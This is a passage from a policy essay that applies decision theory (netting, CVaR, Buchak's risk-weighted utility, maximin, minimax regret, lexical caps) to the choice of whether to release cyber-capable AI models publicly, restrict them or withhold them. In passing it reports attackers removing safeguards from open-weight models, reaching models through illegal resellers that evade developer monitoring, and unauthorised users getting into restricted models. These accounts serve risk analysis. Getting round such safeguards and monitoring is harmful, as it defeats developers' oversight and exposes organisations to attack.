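Finally, the benefits have to arrive in time. Commey's model discounts future harms and benefits at 35% a year. At that rate, public access in the worked example is worse than restricted access if the averted harm arrives five months later than the added harm. At a more ordinary 5%, the delay would have to be almost three years. But discounting understates the problem, because a patch that arrives after the attack averts nothing. When Commey added delays between an open release and its effective use, immediate release of safeguarded weights was only better than giving defenders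 early access if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

### The case for netting

Some security practitioners think subtraction, or netting, is clearly the right approach and that developers and governments fail to apply it. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at the security company Aisle, argues this in *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, published by Help Net Security. She thinks the test should be "Does the aggregate defensive benefit outweigh the offensive advantage?" rather than whether a tool could help an attacker, because a lot of security technology would fail the latter test.

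Baloo cites as a precedent the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. As she describes it, officials assume the flaw is dangerous and ask whether society gains more from disclosure or from secrecy. She also points to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. Attackers can ignore budgets and procurement rules, so she expects restrictions on AI models to hinder security teams more than attackers.

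In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security writer Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Because defenders are currently losing, they also have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Skilled attackers gain less from AI, he argues, because they can already break into almost any organisation with traditional techniques. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developers monitor and block them. They can instead remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones.

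From this, Saxe concludes that closed models with frontier cyber abilities should be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He concedes that releasing them would help some attackers, but he thinks democracies would be in much greater danger if they ran their infrastructure on models that China controls.

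Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* similarly favours giving access to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious actors get it too.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise about open weights has good support, since AISI found GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind. However, defenders can download the same models, so a restriction that sets attackers back only a few months also sets defenders back only a few months, unless defenders are worse at switching to a substitute. There is some evidence that they are. David Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, describes restrictive models as hampering teams while they are responding to an attack and have no time to set up an alternative.

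Saxe's claim that skilled attackers gain little is plausible, but it can't settle whether to release a model because it leaves out everyone else. In Baloo's version, the best case for restrictions is that a capable model lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Commey's decision model includes both skilled attackers and opportunists. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restriction gives up defensive value without reducing what that state can do. Even then, release is better only if the yearly gain to defenders and other users exceeds the extra misuse by opportunists plus a yearly allowance for irreversible losses.

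The weakest claim is that defenders adopt AI quickly. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, from September 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC says the main obstacles to automating defence are organisational. A company has to avoid breaking its own systems, which an attacker doesn't have to worry about. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow and thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up. In *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the NI Cyber Security Centre likewise expects attackers to benefit in the near term and defences to improve later. Baloo herself thinks the current momentum favours attackers, although she expects defenders to gain more in the long run. In the worked example, lowering the chance of quick adoption from 60% to 50% would make restricted access the better choice.

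The best evidence of a large defensive benefit is that Mozilla found 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had found only 22 in an earlier version of the browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. But Mozilla used the model while access was restricted, so its results are weak evidence of how much more harm public access would avert, which is the quantity that Saxe and Baloo need.

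A model that finds software flaws also does little against phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. These were two of the four starting points that accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026, according to the NCSC report covered in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Saxe also wants defenders to use AI to close exposed admin pages and replace weak logins, but that work depends on the same slow organisations.

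Saxe argued on 1 July that "the sky has not fallen", because attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing tactics. The NCSC has since reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 (O Liberal, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). The attackers exploited no new flaws and used common tools, so Saxe was right about the kind of attack. But they worked faster, more persistently and at low cost, and some services went down. The NCSC's chief executive also warns of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, November). A rise in the number of attempts increases expected harm, as a new technique does.

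According to the NCSC, these attackers used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. Restricting the latest closed model would have done little to stop those using open models, which supports Saxe's case for wide access to closed models. But the use of resellers weakens his claim that monitoring keeps attackers away, since the developer presumably sees only the reseller's account. The attacks that used open models are also a reason for caution about his proposal for stronger American open-weight models. He weighs that risk against dependence on Chinese models but quantifies neither.

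Restricted access is a good compromise only if the restrictions work, and unauthorised users had reportedly got into restricted models by June 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If such leaks doubled the added harm from restricted access in the worked example, to $4.02 billion, it would be the best option only for harm weights of 1.26–1.29, down from 1.14–2.59.

Baloo and Saxe make a good case for counting defensive benefit, and a developer that looks only at what attackers could do will restrict too much. But their evidence doesn't show that the net benefit of public access is positive today. Neither of them estimates it, and the worked example depends most on quick adoption, the premise that recent evidence supports least.

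### When the worst case has no limit

The worked example leaves out attacks that cost more than $600 billion. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance, taken from state B's probability, of an attack that adds $10 trillion of harm under public access. The value of public access at *w* = 1 then falls from $6.3 billion to −$3.7 billion. Including another attack that is ten times worse and a tenth as likely would subtract a further $10 billion, as would each later attack that follows the same pattern. If the pattern never ends, expected harm has no limit, even though each attack is a tenth as likely as the one before.

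Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. The number α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found infinite means in most business sectors for losses from 2008 to 2020.

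No finite set of data can prove that the expected loss is infinite, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges. An analyst can always get a finite figure by capping the loss, but the figure then depends on the cap. With a Pareto index of 0.65 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the expected loss per incident is about $30 million if losses are capped at $1 billion and about $360 million if they are capped at $1 trillion, though the historical data may be identical in both cases.

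The economist Martin Weitzman reached a stronger conclusion, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He derived a heavy tail instead of assuming one. Suppose the growth of consumption (what people have to live on) follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from a finite number of observations. Uncertainty about the width thickens the tails, so the probability of a disaster shrinks only as a power of its size. Meanwhile, the value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, because people become desperate as they approach starvation. This growth eventually outweighs the falling probability, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, however much data people have, as long as the amount is finite.

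Weitzman's infinity depends on risk aversion, so a risk-neutral sum in dollars avoids it but still has the simpler problem with Pareto losses. He accepted that a cap removes the infinity. He sets a floor under consumption, which he ties to the value that society puts on its survival. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. He proves that the answer grows without limit as this value rises, so a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

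William Nordhaus, another climate economist, questioned how widely the theorem applies in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem holds only if the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, which no real society would do.

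The theorem also holds only if the tail is very heavy. In Nordhaus's simplified version, a society's risk aversion must exceed the tail index of economic disasters by more than 1. He estimated indices between about 2.3 and 4.5 from declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and from a second set of disasters. An index of 3 would require risk aversion above 4, but Weitzman's figure is 2.

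His most useful objection for a release decision is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. The loss from an unstoppable asteroid may be enormous, but it is the same under every policy, so it drops out of the comparison. Likewise, a catastrophic attack that other models already make possible is part of the baseline and drops out too. Better defences might also prevent some catastrophes. If the tail makes both expected harm and expected benefit infinite, the rule subtracts infinity from infinity and gives no answer until someone sets a cap.

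Weitzman had replied to the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that standard climate models also depend on guesses about extreme damage, and that small changes in the assumed formula can lead to very different policies. He thinks that if Nordhaus rejects the usual formula because of its extreme results, this confirms how much depends on the formula.

For cybersecurity, Nordhaus is probably right that the sum converges. Losses can't exceed the value of everything that could be destroyed, and even a patient attacker would run into backups and manual controls long before reaching that limit. But Weitzman's practical point still holds, because the decision depends on where losses are capped. With everything else in the worked example unchanged, public access beats restricted access only if the catastrophic attack costs less than about $924 billion.

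The maximum possible harm is far higher in biology. An engineered pathogen could in principle kill everyone, and at $10 million per life, the loss of 8 billion people would be $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of that adds $80 billion to expected harm, more than the $67.9 billion estimate for cybercrime. No test of a model could distinguish a yearly chance of one in a million from one in ten million.

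## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

A harm weight counts a dollar of added harm the same whether it comes from routine fraud or from the catastrophic attack in state C. A developer might reasonably accept some extra fraud in return for better defences, but not a 1% chance of adding $600 billion of damage. Several rules reflect this attitude. The mildest adjust the expected value slightly, and the most extreme use only the worst case.

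### Blending in the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* proposed choosing investments to minimise it. In the worked example, the worst 5% of cases for either kind of release consists of state C (1%) and 4 of the 39 percentage points of state B. The CVaR of public access is therefore (1 × −585 + 4 × −15) / 5 = −$129 billion. It is −$3.2 billion for restricted access and zero for withholding.

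Banks also use an older measure, value at risk, which gives only the loss at the edge of the worst 5% of outcomes. For public access that is $15 billion, and it would still be $15 billion if the attack in state C cost ten times as much. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that CVaR accounts for losses beyond that edge and works for estimates made up of a few separate scenarios, like this one.

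A developer can blend CVaR with the expected net benefit:

value of a release option = (1 − *k*) × expected net benefit + *k* × CVaR

At *k* = 0 this is plain subtraction, and public access is the best option, at $6.3 billion. Restricted access becomes the best option when the worst 5% of cases get about 2.4% of the total weight (*k* ≈ 0.024), and it remains so until they get about half (*k* ≈ 0.50), after which withholding is best.

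The blend gives the same result as subtraction with more pessimistic probabilities. State C makes up a fifth of the worst 5%, so its effective probability is (1 − *k*) × 1% + *k* × 20%. That is about 1.5% at *k* = 0.024 and 10.5% at *k* = 0.5, where the effective chance of quick adoption also halves to 30%. These effective probabilities help in judging whether a given *k* is sensible, since few people have intuitions about *k* itself.

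The 5% cutoff is also a choice. If the developer averages over the worst 1% instead, restricted access is the best option for *k* between about 0.005 and 0.14. If it averages over the worst 20%, the range is 0.067 to 0.98. CVaR is also infinite whenever the expected loss is, so it doesn't avoid the problem of heavy tails. Calculating it still requires a probability for state C. If that probability were 2% instead of 1%, the CVaR of public access would fall from −$129 billion to −$243 billion.

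### Is aversion to risk rational?

Many economists would object that the blend confuses how much an outcome is worth with how much weight it should get. In their standard theory, expected utility, a person may be cautious about money because they value the tenth million dollars less than the first. But once they have put a value on each outcome, they should weight that value only by the outcome's probability. On this view, any further aversion to risk is a mistake.

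The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person can also care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

value = worst outcome + *r*(chance of at least the second-worst) × (improvement from worst to second-worst) + …

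If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. Briggs's lecture slides, *Risk*, use the example *r*(*p*) = *p*², which counts an even chance of an improvement as only a quarter of that improvement. With this function, and with dollars standing in for utility, restricted access in the worked example is worth −20 + 0.99² × 21 + 0.6² × 4 = $2.0 billion, and public access is worth −$10.1 billion. Restricted access is the best option when *r* is *p* raised to any power between about 1.2 and 5.9.

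Buchak's case rests partly on choices like those in the Allais paradox. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and three possible results: bad, OK and good. Many people prefer a certain OK result to 89 tickets for OK, 10 for good and 1 for bad, but also prefer 10 tickets for good to 11 for OK when all the other tickets are bad. Expected utility theory can't allow both preferences, because in each pair 89 tickets give the same result whichever option the person takes, and the options differ in the same way on the other 11. Buchak's theory can allow both. If bad is worth 0, OK 1 and good 2, then with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the certain OK result scores 1 and the alternative 0.9901, while 10 tickets for good score 0.02 and 11 for OK score 0.0121.

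Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, explains that her theory is an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people behave. So the choices it endorses have to be reasonable, not just common.

The main objection is that someone who follows the theory may pay to avoid information. Suppose the person who prefers the certain OK result can find out for free, before choosing, whether their ticket is one of the 89. If it is, they get OK whichever option they choose. If it isn't, they will choose a 10-in-11 chance of good, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, over a certain OK, worth 1. Finding out therefore commits them to the option worth 0.9901, which they ranked below the certain OK, so they would pay a small amount not to find out. A developer with these preferences might turn down a free safety test because it knows that a reassuring result would tempt it into a release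 it currently considers too risky.

This is a real drawback, though it doesn't affect every test. In the worked example, a free test that revealed whether defenders would adopt the model quickly would raise the value of the developer's best plan from $2.0 billion to $10.8 billion under the same *r*. Buchak maintains, against Briggs and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that people who follow her theory are rational, but she concedes that their arguments show it has some drawbacks.

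Even if Buchak is right, her theory permits risk aversion without specifying how risk-averse a developer should be. People can choose a cautious lottery ticket for themselves, but when a developer picks *r* or *k*, most of the losses fall on hospitals, firms and individuals who had no part in the choice. That seems to me a better reason to publish *k* than to set it to zero.

### When nobody can defend a single probability

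All the rules so far need a probability for state C, which nobody can derive from past attacks or model tests. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says that American regulation, which has relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, has long neglected this problem, and that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes.

One candidate is maxmin expected utility. The developer lists every set of probabilities it considers reasonable, calculates the expected value of each option under each set, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if they follow this rule.

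The most important condition is a liking for hedges. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If they toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, their chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that such a person likes the coin toss at least as much as either bet. Another condition is that a preference between two gambles never reverses when both are mixed with the same sure payment in the same proportion.

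The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 5%. If the probability of state A stays at 60%, then as the chance of catastrophe rises across that range, the expected net benefit of public access falls from $6.3 billion to −$16.5 billion, and that of restricted access falls from $3.19 billion to $2.35 billion. Under maxmin expected utility, restricted access is the best choice because its lowest expected net benefit is the highest of the three options.

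With state A fixed, only the top of the range matters. The rule favors restricted access if the top is between 1.6% and 16%, the two points where the answer from subtraction changes, so a developer can use the rule without settling most of the argument about the true figure. Even if defenders have no chance of adopting quickly, restricted access has a positive expected value as long as state C is below about 4.8%.

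A softer version, described in *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022), gives the lowest expected value a weight of α and the highest a weight of 1 − α. With the 1–5% range, restricted access beats public access once α exceeds about 0.14, so it takes little pessimism to prefer restricted access.

The difficulty is choosing the range of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from a person's preferences, so their theorem doesn't show which probabilities the evidence supports. Two analysts who agree on everything except whether 1.4% or 1.8% is the highest reasonable figure will reach different decisions. If the range includes every possible probability, it includes one that makes state C certain, and the rule becomes maximin.

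### Maximin and the benefits it ignores

Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, without using probabilities. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* traces it to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted an idea of John von Neumann's. In the example, the worst outcomes are −$585 billion for public access, −$20 billion for restricted access and zero for withholding, so withholding ranks first.

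Critics usually object that maximin ignores benefits, and it does. If restricted access averted $600 billion of harm in state A instead of $6 billion, maximin would still choose withholding, because the −20 in state C wouldn't change. It would also choose withholding if state C had a probability of one in a billion.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, concludes that the maximin rule usually makes regulation worse because it is likely to reduce well-being. He thinks it can be attractive when the worst case is fairly likely, or so bad that even a small probability produces a large expected loss, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then give the same answer. He also makes exceptions for unknown probabilities and fat-tailed losses, which are the ones that matter for a release decision, but warns that even then the rule is troublesome if it sacrifices very large gains.

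Anyone using maximin therefore needs to check how much it sacrifices. The philosopher John Rawls, whose defence of maximin Sunstein discusses, thought the rule made sense when three conditions all held: probabilities are unavailable, the alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept, and people care little about gains above what maximin guarantees. Stephen Gardiner, who built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, illustrates them with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, it would be reckless to risk being shot for an extra $50.

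Critics reply that the rule is trivial under these conditions, since anyone would remove a catastrophic risk if they lost almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein thinks the rule can still be reasonable when the loss is larger, depending on how much worse the worst case is and how much people give up to avoid it. For example, one option might yield 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first, which is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal.

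Public access compares badly with restricted access on this test. Its best case is up to $25 billion better, but its worst case is $565 billion worse. The choice between withholding and restricted access is much closer, because withholding avoids a possible loss of $20 billion and gives up a possible gain of $5 billion. Withholding isn't absurd on the size of the outcomes alone, but Rawls's conditions hold only weakly here. A $20 billion loss is hardly unacceptable to society, and the forgone $5 billion is itself harm to companies and hospitals that better defences would have prevented.

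They fit biology better, where defenders may gain little from a model and the worst case could be a pandemic.

Economists have also objected that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this for cases of pure uncertainty, because measuring someone's aversion to a risk requires a probability. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that such cases exist, since an observer can infer probabilities from any choice. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds.

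The objection holds against maximin when the uncertainty has limits, and Sunstein admits that it usually does. If state A has a 60% probability, a developer that can rule out a chance of catastrophe above 16% knows enough to prefer restricted access to withholding on expected value. The developer has to defend only that modest claim, so maximin is hard to justify here.

Someone without probabilities might instead treat every state as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. In the example, this also favours withholding, since restricted access averages (5 + 1 − 20) / 3 = −$4.7 billion. But if an analyst splits state A into five versions, according to which industry adopts the model first, the average for restricted access becomes positive and the principle favours it instead. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and here the result depends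 on how many rows the analyst puts in the table.

### Minimising regret

Like maximin, minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it does count benefits. An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option for that state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| State of the world | Best net benefit | Regret: public access | Regret: restricted access | Regret: withholding |
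|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick adoption | 30 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| B: slow adoption | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| C: catastrophic attack | 0 | 585 | 20 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | 585 | 25 | 30 |

Restricted access wins narrowly. If leaks doubled the harm it adds in state C from $24 billion to $48 billion, its largest regret would be $44 billion and withholding would win. The rule's result depends fairly little on whether the benefits of public access are $30 billion or $300 billion, because restricted access and withholding would both forgo nearly all of them, and withholding would always forgo $5 billion more.

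Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody picks. Suppose a government bans public access. The best net benefit in state A is now $5 billion, so the largest regret of withholding falls from $30 billion to $5 billion, while that of restricted access is $20 billion. A developer that had chosen restricted access would now withhold the model, although neither option had changed. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post on comparing options without treating inaction as the default, reports the same dependence in most of the views it considers. This dependence is hard to defend in a release decision, where regulators and lawyers often remove options from the list.

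### Changes or totals

All the verdicts above rest on outcomes measured as changes from withholding. This choice of baseline doesn't affect the verdict under subtraction, but it can decide the verdict under most risk-averse rules.

Suppose yearly losses from cybercrime are $500 billion in states A, B and C if the developer withholds the model. In a fourth state, D, a rival's model reaches attackers anyway, which is plausible because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones. Losses in that state are $700 billion if the developer withholds its model, $650 billion with public access and $600 billion with restricted access, which gives defenders a head start.

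| Total yearly losses ($ billion) | Public access | Restricted access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick adoption | 470 | 495 | 500 |
| B: slow adoption | 515 | 499 | 500 |
| C: catastrophic attack | 1,085 | 520 | 500 |
| D: a rival's model reaches attackers | 650 | 600 | 700 |
| Worst total | 1,085 | 600 | 700 |
| Worst change from withholding | −585 | −20 | 0 |

Maximin on totals picks restricted access, because its worst-case loss is $600 billion, compared with $700 billion for withholding. Maximin on changes still picks withholding, because withholding counts as zero change in every state, even state D, where it leaves the world $100 billion worse off than restricted access would.

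CVaR's ranking also depends on whether outcomes are measured as changes or totals. If state D has a 5% probability, taken from state B, the average change in the worst 5% of cases is still zero for withholding and −$3.2 billion for restricted access. But the average total loss in the worst 5% is $700 billion for withholding and $600 billion for restricted access, so the ranking reverses. Expected net benefit and minimax regret give the same ranking either way, because both compare the options within each state, so the starting level of losses cancels out.

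Maximin on changes also favours whatever the developer treats as the starting point. If the model is already public, changes are measured from public release. Moving to restricted access would then cost $25 billion in state A, and withholding would cost $50 billion in state D, so maximin would leave the model public. With the same estimates, a developer that had not yet released the model would withhold it, so the rule mostly favours doing nothing.

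Greaves and three other philosophers give a more general argument against risk aversion about changes. In one of their examples, the value of the world depends on a coin toss. If nobody acts, it is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Action A raises these values to 20 and 10. Action B leaves 10 on heads but gives slightly more than 20 on tails. Both actions give an even chance of 10, and B's other outcome is better than A's, so anyone who cares only about how the world goes should choose B. But A always adds 10, while B adds either nothing or slightly more than 20. Someone averse to risk in their own contribution may therefore choose A, and someone using maximin on changes will choose A however large B's advantage on tails is.

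The problem gets worse when several people reason this way. Suppose two developers can each give a model to defenders in a different industry. Each release yields a net benefit of $10 billion if attackers concentrate on that industry and a net harm of $1 billion if they concentrate on the other. Together, the two releases are certain to produce a net benefit of $9 billion. But each developer withholds its model because it focuses on the worst change it could cause. Greaves and colleagues use a similar case with two donors to argue that such preferences can't come purely from a wish to do good.

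They don't claim that such preferences are always wrong, and a developer may have other reasons to care about its own contribution. Courts and customers will hold it responsible for attacks that used its model, but rarely for attacks that a better-equipped defender would have stopped. But that is a reason to give harm a weight above 1, which a developer can do while still acknowledging that withholding the model carries risk. A government is responsible for total losses, whoever causes them, so it has much less excuse for measuring only changes in losses.

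Using totals can also leave maximin unable to choose between the options. If we add a state in which a war causes $2 trillion of losses whatever the developer does, the worst total is the same for all three. An analyst can fix this by comparing the next-worst states, or by leaving out disasters that the release doesn't affect. The second fix requires judging which disasters the model could make better or worse. In state D, a developer could easily get that wrong by assuming that its release doesn't affect the harm from a rival's model.

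## Putting the avoidance of catastrophe first

Under most of the rules so far, a large enough benefit can outweigh any chance of catastrophe. Maximin doesn't allow this, but it ignores how likely the catastrophe is. Lexical priority doesn't allow it either, and it takes probability into account. A developer following this rule first compares options by their chance of catastrophe, and considers ordinary harms and benefits only to choose between options that tie. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

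### A strict form and a capped form

In the strict form, the developer picks the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers net benefit only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, describes a formal version that gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't. The second covers ordinary gains and losses. The expected value of the first score is minus the probability of catastrophe, so an option that is even slightly less likely to lead to catastrophe wins, however much worse it does on the second score.

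In the capped form, the developer sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, rejects every option above it, and picks the remaining option with the highest expected net benefit.

Both forms need a definition of catastrophe. Suppose it means at least $100 billion of added harm in a year, which is of the same order as OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and its probability is capped at 1 in 1,000 a year. In the worked example, public access adds that much harm only in state C, which has a probability of 1 in 100. That is ten times the cap, so public access fails. Restricted access never adds more than $24 billion of harm, so it passes, and its expected net benefit of $3.19 billion is higher than the zero from withholding.

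| Added harm that counts as a catastrophe | Chance under public access | Chance under restricted access | Chance under withholding | Choice under either form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Public access |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0 | 0 | Restricted access |
| $20 billion | 40% | 1% | 0 | Withholding |

If the line for a catastrophe is set at $20 billion, the $24 billion of damage that restricted access adds in state C also counts as a catastrophe, so restricted access fails too. Restricted access wins with any line above $24 billion and up to $600 billion. That range is wide, but calling $20 billion of damage catastrophic is an ordinary use of the word.

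The two forms can lead to different decisions once restricted access carries any chance of catastrophe. Suppose the line stays at $100 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that a spy obtains the model through a vetted company and causes $100 billion of damage. This adds $100,000 a year to expected harm. Under the capped form, restricted access is still clearly the better choice. Under the strict form, the developer has to withhold the model, giving up $3.19 billion a year to avoid $100,000 a year in expected harm.

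### The case for priority

The best argument for putting catastrophe first is that some losses leave nobody able to correct the mistake. After an ordinary bad release, the developer can restrict the model, vendors can fix the flaws that attackers used, and everyone can decide better next time. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, defend a version of the strict form. As Stefánsson explains, they call a catastrophe "terminal" if nothing after it makes any difference. Human extinction is the clearest example. No benefit could compensate for it, because nobody would be left to receive one. Small risks also add up over time, and a 1% yearly chance of a terminal catastrophe leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

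The argument from irreversibility is much weaker for a $600 billion cyberattack, because people could rebuild most of what they lost, other than the lives. It is stronger for open weights, which a developer can't recall.

Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that tail estimates are hard to trust. Under subtraction, fairly small changes in the probability or cost of the catastrophic attack reverse the verdict on public access. The capped form rules out public access with or without those changes, so the developer doesn't have to decide which figures are right. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could ever outweigh any chance of a public health catastrophe, but he grants that a lexical rule may work better in practice when probabilities are too vague for a calculation.

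This defence suits the capped form better than the strict form. To apply the strict form, a developer has to know which option has the lowest probability of catastrophe, and vague estimates may not show that. The cap only requires the developer to judge whether an option's probability is above or below 1 in 1,000. That is still hard when the probability is close to the cap. If the probability of state C is 0.09%, public access is under the cap and is chosen, because its expected net benefit is $11.5 billion against $3.4 billion for restricted access. At 0.11% it is over the cap, and the developer gives up about $8 billion a year because of a difference that no test could detect.

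### Small risks that add up

The best-known objection to a cap comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. You believe that killing a deliberate attacker to save others is right and that killing an innocent person is always wrong, but you don't know whether either skier realises what they are doing. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and it is 8% for each. Each shot is then allowed on its own. But if the chances are independent, shooting both carries a 15% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit.

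The same thing happens with AI releases. If two models each have an independent 0.08% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, both pass a cap of 0.1%, but their combined chance is about 0.16%.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both. A bomb technician who can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but sets it off by cutting both, isn't a counterexample, because cutting either wire is only right if she leaves the other alone. The cap can allow each release and forbid the pair even when the two releases don't interact in this way.

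Huemer thinks the obvious reply, applying the cap to the total risk, fails for policies that cover many actions. He gives the example of criminal trials. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of ever punishing an innocent person is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.01%. After 10,000 convictions, the chance that at least one innocent person has been punished is about 63%, so a cap on the total would force the courts to close.

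This is less of a problem for AI, because developers release a handful of major models a year rather than thousands, so a yearly budget for catastrophic risk is at least conceivable. But Huemer also asks whose actions should count. If each developer counts only its own releases, ten developers can each use up a 0.1% allowance and together create a risk of about 1%. If each developer counts everyone's releases, a cautious one may have to withhold a fairly safe model because a careless rival released first. A government could divide a total allowance among developers, but a single company has no good way to do so.

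A planner also can't apply a cap on catastrophic risk case by case. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) shows that ignoring catastrophic risk below some threshold can make separate judgements about each policy conflict with a judgement about all of them together. To avoid this, a planner would have to evaluate at once every policy she will ever consider, which he says is obviously not feasible. A risk budget for one industry over one year is a rough substitute, but it doesn't account for risk building up over time. A model that stays available for ten years with a 0.1% yearly risk carries a total risk of about 1%.

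In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts the conflict between the parts and the whole, and proposes that people with absolute moral rules should judge each choice separately and give a combination no verdict of its own. If shooting each skier is right, so is shooting both, even with a single bullet. He admits the awkward consequence that whether you may kill the same two people depends on whether you could have shot them separately. If the only available shot would hit both, there is just one choice, its risk is over the limit, and you may not shoot. This would be a serious loophole in a release policy, because a developer could get two models past the cap by releasing them separately when a single product that combined them would fail.

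Another reply, which Huemer also considers, is to limit the risk to each individual instead of the risk that anyone is harmed. He objects that with a limit of 10% per person, a soldier could not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but could pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each resident would face only a 10% risk. Such a limit is particularly unsuitable for catastrophes, which are bad largely because they harm so many people at once.

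### A large weight instead of a priority

Huemer's own solution is to stop putting the avoidance of catastrophe first. If the reason against an act that is certain to cause a catastrophe has a large but finite weight, the reason against an act with a 1% chance of causing it has 1% of that weight. Two small risks then count as two small reasons, so judging each risk separately no longer conflicts with judging their total.

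In the worked example, multiplying all gains and losses in state C by about 15 reproduces the cap almost exactly, because restricted access then beats public access whenever state C is more likely than 1 in 1,000. A developer that insists on the cap is therefore treating a $565 billion difference in this choice as if it were worth more than $8 trillion.

The two approaches can give different answers when the benefits are very large. Suppose the chance of state C is the original 1%, but public access would avert about $170 billion of harm in state A instead of $40 billion. Public access is then the better option with the multiplier of 15, but it still fails under the cap, and would fail even if it averted $170 trillion. This makes the multiplier more plausible for cyberattacks, where the harms on both sides are mostly financial. The case for the cap is stronger for a terminal catastrophe,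 since a developer would struggle to justify any particular multiplier.

### When tiny probabilities decide

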